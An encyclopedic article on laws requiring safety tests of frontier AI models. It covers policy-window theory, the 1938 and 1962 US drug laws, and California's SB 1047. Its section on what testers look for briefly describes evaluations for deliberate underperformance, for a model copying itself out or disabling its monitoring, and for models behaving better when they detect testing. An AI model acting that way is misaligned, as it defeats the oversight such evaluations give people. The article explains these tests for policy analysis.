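# Laws requiring safety tests of AI before release, and the political openings their advocates try to use

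## What a testing mandate is and what a policy window is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, though in most places no law requires this. A testing mandate is a law that requires a developer to carry out such tests, submit to them or pay for them, and sets a penalty for not doing so. Legislators have proposed many mandates but enacted few. Advocates often say that a mandate can pass only during a "policy window," a limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political situation coincide.

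### What testers look for

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before people outside the company can use it. Most of it concerns four dangers. For weapons, testers ask the model questions that would stump someone making a pathogen or a nerve agent, and specialists grade the answers. Alternatively, they compare novices who have the model's help on a laboratory task with novices who don't. For hacking, testers put the model on a closed network with planted security holes and count how many it finds and exploits. For deception, they give the model a reason to mislead, such as a hint that a high score will bring restrictions, and check for a deliberately low score. For escape from control, they watch whether a model on a sealed-off computer tries to copy itself out or switch off its monitoring, and whether it could succeed.

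Testers also try to get past the safeguards by prompting the model for help it should refuse (red teaming). They examine both the model alone and the whole product, including its filters and tools. These tests are inexact, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

Testing at release is rather late, because a developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and a duty tied to release does not cover that use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes checks before training instead. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned training run. Later, they would submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, covering expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Eventually, training runs might need advance approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk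 biological experiments do.

### Four choices in every mandate

Whoever drafts a mandate has to decide which models it covers, who tests them, what happens after a bad result, and who enforces the rule.

It is hard to specify which models a law covers because "frontier AI" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. The voluntary commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard is adequate for a pledge, but a court would have trouble applying it because it changes with every release. Most drafters therefore use a compute threshold, so that the law covers a model if its training took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October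 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26, a figure that many American bills have kept.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the compute threshold as a practical proxy for risk because it is objective and available early enough to act on, though indirect. The threshold also keeps the number of regulated models small. But it stays fixed while training runs grow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, developers whose largest training runs use a tenth of the threshold amount will reach it in about twenty months. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the Act contains no formula for updating it automatically. None of these regimes has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures that companies report.

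A second, newer weakness is that developers can now make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on this kind of computing. In its illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. Those numbers are not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a dangerous model could be trained with a hundredth of the computing set by the American threshold.

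A developer that tests its own model knows it best but also has the most to gain from a clean result. An outside auditor is more independent, though less so if the developer picks and pays the firm. Some bills would have government license or designate these auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Government can also test models itself. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by agreement with developers, not under a statute.

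A bad test result can lead to anything from a paragraph in a published report to a ban on release. The enforcer may be a state attorney general who sues for fines, a specialized agency, or private plaintiffs. A fine that is small compared with the revenue from a new model will not delay the model's release much.

### Taking a test and passing it

The main designs run roughly from weak to strong:

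| Design | What the developer must do | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Write down how it manages severe risks, and publish it | Only what the plan itself promises |
| Self-testing | Run tests before release and report or record the results | Usually a duty to describe the risk and the response |
| Third-party audit | Let an outside body check whether it keeps its plan, or whether the plan is adequate | A critical report |
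| Government test | Give a public body access to the model before release | Officials know, but the release may still go ahead |
| Release gate | Meet a stated condition, or obtain approval, before release | No release |

A law that only requires companies to publish plans and report incidents is a transparency law. It prescribes no tests, so it is not strictly a testing mandate, though newspapers often treat it as one. Adding an audit requirement to such a law would mostly check companies against their own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally require companies "simply to have some kind of safety and security policies". The paper also mentions a softer alternative to an audit requirement, in which developers who submit to audits gain some protection from lawsuits.

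The order in the table is not strict. An auditor who can hold up a release has more power than a government laboratory whose findings nobody has to act on. The most important difference between mandates is whether the developer has to pass a test or only take it. If the law only requires testing, a company can get alarming results, file them on time and legally release the model the next day. A requirement to pass means that someone must set the passing mark in advance and someone must have the power to block a release. Both are politically difficult, because the science behind any particular mark is open to dispute and an agency that can block releases will be blamed for delays as well as disasters.

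*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, scores testing separately from approval and licensing. It awards its top tier for evaluation to countries that have red teaming, system-level evaluation and pre-deployment assessment all in place, so a country could earn top marks for testing without any power to stop a release. Some bills try to get around the problem with emergency orders, which let the government suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. These orders don't require a passing mark, but they work only if officials spot the danger in time.

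### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "policy window" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why the federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. The book dealt with health and transport and drew on 240 interviews, according to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016). Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet partly by luck.

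Kingdon described three such streams in government. In the problem stream, a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing program turn conditions that people have long put up with into problems that demand action. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and rework each other's, often for years, until a few look workable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest-group pressure and what politicians take to be the national mood. A window opens when the three streams can be joined. The people who join them are policy entrepreneurs, who spend time, reputation or money on a proposal they favor. Because they cannot create the opening themselves, they usually prepare a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to, which is why Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

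Policy windows also close. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists reasons drawn from Kingdon, including that a crisis passes, a key person leaves, people generally feel the effort is going nowhere, no single alternative emerges, or the problem has "been seemingly fixed". Advocates of strong mandates have reason to worry about the last of these, since a weak law may satisfy enough legislators to close the window.

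### Disasters and fading attention

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that push a problem onto the agenda. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful, and concentrated in a place or group, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effects differ greatly. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, whose effects were intangible while the spilled oil was plainly visible, led to less concrete results.

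A disaster's effect on policy depends on more than the damage it causes. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field and that they can mobilize interest groups, some of which work to contain the issue instead of expanding it. Lecture slides at MIT OpenCourseWare report that witnesses before Congress on hurricanes talked about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Witnesses on earthquakes who had no particular event in mind talked about the federal program for reducing earthquake hazards. Earthquake specialists formed a cohesive coalition with its own agenda for prevention. A disaster therefore does more for prevention where an organized group already knows what it wants.

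*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay that favors halting frontier development, sets out conditions for an AI incident to produce an effective response. Among other things, the incident must be sudden and unexpected, and people must attribute it to AI and turn against further development because of it. An AI-assisted pandemic would be horrifying enough, but investigators might never establish AI's part in it, and governments might respond by buying more AI for medicine. After a cyberattack on a power grid, people could argue that defenders need better AI too. The essay's grades are based on its writers' judgment rather than data, but its point about attribution fits Birkland's contrast between visible oil and invisible radiation.

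The economist Anthony Downs gave a more pessimistic account in a 1972 essay on the "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts care about a problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and is confident that society can solve it quickly. Interest declines as people learn what a solution would cost and whom it would hurt, and after that the issue only occasionally regains attention. Downs thought the cycle could still achieve something, because agencies and programs created during the period of enthusiasm tend to outlive it. By that reasoning, a modest testing office set up while public interest is high may be worth more than a strong bill that narrowly fails.

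### Do the theories hold up?

Researchers cite Kingdon's approach far more often than they test it. A review that Cairney and Jones rely on found that, of 1,933 publications citing the approach, 311 applied it, and 39 of those stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then read 41 studies, mostly from a specialist's list of good examples, and found three that tested hypotheses or something close to them. In one, a survey on violence prevention in Texas schools, Robinson and Eller found that the same people took part in defining the problem and in devising solutions, so the two streams were not separate. In another, Howlett used quantitative data from Canada and found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, are far more common than random ones.

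Interest in Kingdon's framework has grown since. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 applications of it between 2014 and 2022. They concede the critics' point that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on definitions, but they point to a newer research program with common hypotheses. Proponents of a rival theory, punctuated equilibrium, dispute that proposals ripen slowly. They argue that sudden surges of attention can bring radical change through institutions with no attachment to the old policy.

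The most damaging objection is that the framework relies on hindsight. A researcher will find a problem that people cared about, a draft and a willing majority behind any law that passed, because laws do not pass without them. The framework also sets no threshold for how much attention is enough, so if a bill fails, the same facts can support either the claim that the window never opened or the claim that it opened and nobody used it.

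In August 2025, Kauffman's *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* reported a narrowing window in Congress and a "rare moment of alignment". In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* still gave a federal AI standard long odds for the year. Kingdon's theory gives no way to determine whether Congress missed a window in 2025 or lobbyists were just hopeful. Howlett's result helps somewhat, because the dates of elections and new Congresses are known in advance, so claims about windows tied to them can be checked.

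### Studies of AI policy

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023) is the most detailed application to AI. Schiff coded about 2,300 pages in 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Of 274 mentions of focusing events, nearly 96 percent concerned technical advances, geopolitics, industry adoption and the like. Scandals, disasters and protests made up the rest. Schiff was the only coder, looked mainly at the executive branch, and used a looser definition of focusing event than Birkland's, but the imbalance is still large. Federal officials were paying attention to AI mostly as a race to win, and that kind of attention does little for a testing bill. Schiff judged the window "not yet closed".

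*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a December 2021 email survey of 7,355 state legislators, answered by 129 offices in 44 states, and on four case studies of AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support across parties at first, because AI was not yet associated with either one. Sponsors could place a bill in whichever policy field was least partisan, a tactic the study calls "subsystem shopping". Agreement shrank as lobbying grew more coordinated and debate moved from soft measures to stronger ones. Only about 2 percent of those surveyed responded, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of the early agreement than of the later division. The trend is still a bad sign for testing mandates, which are among the stronger measures.

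Scholars disagree about whether ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was a focusing event with consequences. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that a sense of crisis over threats to humanity changed the British government's approach. The launch made little difference in the European Parliament, where narratives about AI remained remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024, according to a study by Goldmann and Plümer summarized in CAIS's *How the European Parliament Discussed AI* (2026). Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch as a focusing event that gave the largest technology companies more power over policy. The companies a testing law is meant to restrain may therefore be the best prepared to use the policy window such an event opens.

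### What a bill needs in Washington

In the United States, the politics stream runs through a fixed series of votes. A member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills die in committee. The full House can pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and it takes 60 of the 100 votes to stop them. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, but they are confined to taxes and spending, so a duty to test AI models would be unlikely to qualify. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Bills that haven't passed both chambers when the two-year Congress ends expire, which gives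 some urgency to the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the seating of the new Congress.

Federal law can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can do this expressly, or courts can infer it where a state rule conflicts with a federal one. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state laws on AI. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that under the Senate's 60-vote rule, Republicans in the Congress elected in 2024 needed seven Democratic senators to pass such a plan and would have to offer them something in return. That gives people who want federal safety rules an opening, though LawAI thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would come of it.

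## How drug testing became law in the United States, 1938 and 1962

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Congress gave it that power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Both times, the bill had been in Congress for more than a year, and a drug disaster preceded its passage. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the 1938 law, notes that scholars of regulation commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The drug laws fit that pattern only roughly. The disaster before the 1938 law led to a testing requirement that no earlier draft had contained, and the one before the 1962 law saved a bill that had been written to address a different problem.

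### A drug bill with no testing clause

Before 1938 a company could legally sell a poisonous medicine as long as the label did not misdescribe it. The FDA, then part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced a 1906 law by acting against offending products already on the market. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace that law. A small group, mostly FDA officials and department lawyers, wrote a draft. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it in June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

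The law professor David Cavers, one of the bill's drafters, described its history soon afterwards in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He wrote that the bill's opponents included affected businesses in every congressional district, and that newspapers barely covered the bill because they feared for their advertising revenue. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Roosevelt sent Congress one message of support but gave other laws priority. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935, but the House rejected a compromise in 1936 by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

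The FDA had evidence that products legal under the 1906 law were harming people. It had assembled some of them in an exhibit that a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history, the exhibit included an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly.

But none of the drafts would have made companies prove a drug safe before selling it. Cavers thought that a licensing system, if feasible, would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted one. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific and administrative problems of running one.

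### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. A few animal experiments, or a look at the medical journals, would have revealed the danger. The mixture killed 105 patients, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and many of them were children.

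The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the drug because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to seize it.

The deaths were a focusing event in Birkland's sense, sudden and traceable to one product from one maker. They also exposed a gap in the pending bill. Cavers concedes that they might well have occurred even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier drafts, because those would only have made it easier to seize a dangerous drug after it reached the shops. Within weeks, Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill to bar the sale of any drug not generally recognized as safe unless the seller held an official finding that it was "not unsafe".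 Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky offered a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill. Roosevelt signed that bill on June 25, 1938.

The testing proposal came after the problem, whereas in Kingdon's account proposals usually come first. But there was already a bill to which it could be added, a sponsor who had spent four years on that bill, and an agency that could enforce the resulting law.

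The disaster did much less for the rest of the bill. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which the FDA's allies considered too weak to police it. Apple growers, who resented federal limits on pesticide residues, got the House to accept a court-review clause so broad that the secretary of agriculture preferred keeping the 1906 law. A conference committee softened the clause. These disputes give some reason to doubt the FDA history's claim that public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers, a partisan, never saw much reason to doubt that some law would pass, and months after one did, he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it.

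The new-drug section required a company to file full reports of its safety investigations, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labeling. The secretary of agriculture could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if they did not show the drug to be safe, or if there was too little information to tell. In the text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the secretary refused it or postponed the date, and he could postpone it only to the 180th day. A company could therefore sell a new drug if the government did not act in time. Copeland's separate bill would have kept a drug off the market until officials made a finding.

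### Kefauver's price bill

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, was initially concerned with drug prices. His antitrust subcommittee opened hearings in 1959, and a main theme was that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Doctors did not pay for the drugs they prescribed and had little reason to be skeptical. Requiring proof that a drug worked was partly a way to stop patients from wasting money. Kefauver's bill, introduced in April 1961, also sought to weaken the industry's patents, which was its most controversial part.

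The Kennedy administration was sympathetic but busy. Wilbur Cohen, who handled its health legislation, recalled in an interview for the National Library of Medicine (1974) that the patent question was "problem number 37" in 1961, far behind Medicare and school funding. But in April 1962, three months before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, Kennedy urged the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to pass the bill without the part that would have forced companies to license their patents. In his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), he asked the committee to keep the bill's safeguards for the "reliability and effectiveness" of drugs and to add a power to withdraw approval where there was substantial doubt about a drug's safety or efficacy.

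The bill still lacked votes, so Cohen negotiated with Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug companies, and with staff for the committee's leading Republicans. Nobody invited Kefauver's side, since Cohen expected it to refuse any compromise. The talks produced twelve amendments that, in the interviewer's words, "had really sort of gutted the bill". On the Senate floor in June, Kefauver denounced the "secret meeting", and the administration then disowned the amendments. By early summer the bill looked likely to die.

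### Thalidomide and the law of October 1962

On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* reported on its front page how Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. Taken during pregnancy, the drug had deformed at least 10,000 children in Europe and fewer than 50 in the United States, according to Capital & Main. The American cases occurred because the manufacturer had given doctors samples. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that some 20,000 American patients had taken the drug in an unregulated trial. The 1938 Act exempted drugs intended only for investigation by qualified experts, so a company could distribute an unapproved drug widely as long as it didn't sell it.

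Congress moved within weeks. In August Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sent amendments to strengthen the bill, and he signed it on October 10. Time's *Medicine* column credited the national shock over thalidomide, not Kefauver's three years of investigation. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed the 1938 rules as follows:

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
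|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe, and there is "substantial evidence" that it does what the label claims |
| If the agency stays silent | The company may sell | The company may not sell |
| Time to decide | 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency postpones | 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing, longer by agreement |
| Drugs handed out for trials | Exempt under agency rules | The agency may require animal tests first, and records and reports; investigators must seek patients' consent, with exceptions |
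| A dangerous drug already on sale | Suspension after a hearing | Also immediate suspension for an "imminent hazard" |

The rules on trials and consent addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide in the United States, but the requirement that drugs be effective did not. Thalidomide maimed children, which had nothing to do with whether it worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. The efficacy requirement became law because it was already in the bill when the news broke. Kefauver's own priority was price competition, but Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase it, as *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, notes.

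Cohen, an insider, made the same point. He said Congress was going to pass something after thalidomide, but it could have been little more than a declaration against thalidomide, and the earlier bargaining helped determine what the law contained. He had also studied the history of the 1938 Act to see what Tugwell had failed to get, and asked himself what would still matter in ten or thirty years. He chose a rule on good manufacturing practice, which also became law.

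### What the efficacy rule cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman 1973), the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's effects, found that the law harmed patients on balance. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs built on a single compound that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the law was responsible, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–62. It assumes that companies have a target number of drugs on the market, which depends on recent prescriptions and spending on doctors, and that they close part of the gap to that target each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved on useless ones, and that the net effect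 resembled a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

The conclusion depends heavily on that projection. The annual count of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model, which is based on only fifteen yearly observations, treats this slump as an effect of market conditions and predicts a recovery that never came. However, a cruder check supports the same conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

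McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal, under the same title. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" in policy circles for attempts to measure whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or too slowly. Two other economists, Grabowski and Vernon, concluded in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had been a major cause of rising costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large firms. A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, which suggests how much can be lost by keeping to the ordinary pace in an emergency.

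However, when the FDA reviewed the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 for safety alone, it found about a third of them ineffective. This bears out Kefauver's complaint but doesn't refute Peltzman, because keeping good drugs off the market could still do more harm than selling useless ones. The review was not 98 percent complete until 1984, so a regulator that starts late may spend decades reviewing products already on sale.

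Peltzman's figure is of limited use for AI because it concerns the efficacy rule. The article does not assess the law's effects on safety, and bills to test AI models do not require developers to show that the models are useful. Delaying a useful product would still cause losses, though. A 180-day review is a small part of the years it takes to develop a drug, but it could be a large part of the time before a developer replaces a model.

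### An FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI*, argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier models, which would in effect require an agency's permission before release. It lists three urgent priorities for regulators and four further steps to pursue seriously before they apply approval regulation to these models.

The analogy between drugs and AI models is weakest on intended use. The 1938 Act required a drug to be safe under the conditions its label proposed, and since 1962 a drug must also do what its label claims. A general-purpose model has no equivalent label, because the same system writes code, drafts letters and answers questions about viruses. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, but a medical device has a stated purpose to test against.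 A required test for frontier models would have to check for named dangers instead, such as help with making a pathogen, which makes the 1938 safety law a better precedent than the 1962 efficacy law.

Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in drugs. Diethylene glycol kills laboratory animals, and anyone can repeat the experiment. A test that finds no danger in an AI model is much less conclusive. Advocates can reply that drug testing became law without an exact passing mark. The 1938 Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the 1962 law defined substantial evidence by what qualified experts could fairly conclude from well-controlled studies. Cavers's doubts about the science of licensing did not prevent either law. This reply is fair only up to a point, because by 1962 Congress could name the controlled clinical trial as the method it wanted, and AI testers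 have no method of comparable standing.

Congress could also rely on an existing agency, the FDA, whose officials had enforced the old law, knew its gaps and helped write the replacement. CAISI can test AI models, but it has no comparable history of enforcement. A new agency would also need enough money to do its work. According to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, Congress has failed to fund the FDA adequately each time it passed a significant drug reform, and the agency has turned to solutions that drew drug companies into the regulatory process.

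The drug disasters had identifiable victims, whereas the worst harms that people fear from AI have mostly not occurred. Inspectors used sales slips to trace the elixir to households, and in one case to a bottle left on a grave. Thalidomide shows that a disaster can help pass a law even when few of its victims are American. But its injuries were unmistakable and doctors could connect them to one drug, while AI's part in a disaster may be hard to establish.

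From 1938 to 1962, American law controlled the sale of new drugs but largely exempted those that companies gave out for trials beforehand, which is how thalidomide reached American patients. A law that required safety tests before an AI model's release but ignored its use inside the company would leave a similar gap. Unlike an unreleased drug, which harms only the people who take it, an unreleased model could harm people who have never heard of it if it escaped control or helped an employee attack a network.

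## California: the testing bill vetoed in 2024 and the transparency law of 2025

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test frontier models before releasing them or using them internally. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same author, which requires developers to publish safety plans but doesn't specify what they must test. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so either measure could have shaped the industry well beyond the state.

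### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models (versions trained further) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

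The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little supervision, did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

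Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards.

The main testing duty applied before release and before any use other than training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. This was a fairly weak release gate, because no official had to approve anything and the developer decided for itself whether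 the risk was unreasonable. The state could only challenge that decision in court.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The attorney general could have sought court orders against any violation, but fines only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million floor, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

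### What Wiener gave up

Early drafts of the bill also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if they used less computing. Wiener dropped that clause and added the $100 million floor to reassure smaller companies. The changes made the bill clearer but also exposed it to Newsom's later objection that it ignored small models.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity to oversee the development of the models the bill covered. In August, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic, Wiener replaced the planned enforcement agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve audit rules and new thresholds. He also removed criminal penalties for perjury and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable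 assurance" that a model was safe. The limit on fines was also added that month. Anthropic had argued that testing methods were too immature for officials to prescribe and that the prospect of liability would make companies careful. After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, and that the issue was whether AI would make it easier.

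The most serious technical objection concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. The developer cannot then stop others from removing the safeguards. A developer that had to account for such changes in its tests might conclude that it could never safely publish its best model. Supporters could answer that this would be the right conclusion if the model could help someone kill thousands of people. The final text also required a shutdown capability only for models still under the developer's control. Still, the bill would have put more pressure on open-weight developers than on companies that sell access through their own servers.

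The bill would have directly affected few startups, since few of them spend $100 million on training one model. Their better argument was that many of them build products on open-weight models from larger companies, and would be hurt if those companies stopped publishing them.

Opponents also said that nobody yet knew how to test for these dangers reliably, so a developer could not tell in advance what would satisfy a court. The bill addressed this with a flexible standard, under which a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. This standard would do little unless at least some developers tested well.

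Finally, critics such as Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna thought regulation should be left to the federal government. They had a point, because fifty different testing laws would be a burden and a state has less access to classified knowledge about weapons. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. After the veto, Wiener complained in a post quoted by Legal Dive that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

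Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. In late August, 70 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, told respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines. In its poll, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Each side accused the other of loaded wording, and both were partly right. The institute's question mentioned no costs, and the Chamber's emphasized fines on small startups, which the bill would almost never have covered. The results suggest that most people liked the idea of safety tests but had no fixed opinion of the bill.

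The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly.

### Newsom's veto and the size objection

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case, agreeing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that the state had a role to play. But he objected to a threshold based on cost and computing. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions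 or with sensitive data.

Newsom did not name a small model that was as dangerous as a large one, but his objection has become stronger now that developers can make smaller models more capable after training. SB 1047 only partly allowed for such changes. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the 10^26 computing threshold, but not the $100 million floor, which was set in the statute. A dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the computing threshold.

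Even if small models are dangerous too, the bill could still have been better than nothing. Its threshold decided which developers had to test, and a large model that turned out to be harmless could still be sold. The natural remedy would be to cover small models as well. But many more companies would then have had to comply, so Newsom could hardly ask for that while also complaining that the bill was too strict.

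His complaint about use has a better answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and writes the newsletter thezvi, replied that rules about what people do with AI systems cannot be enforced if developers may build unsafe ones. This is mostly right for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help making a nerve agent will not follow rules about use. Such rules make more sense for harms like biased hiring decisions, where the user is a company that regulators can find.

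In his veto message, the governor also asked for a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### From the expert report to SB 53

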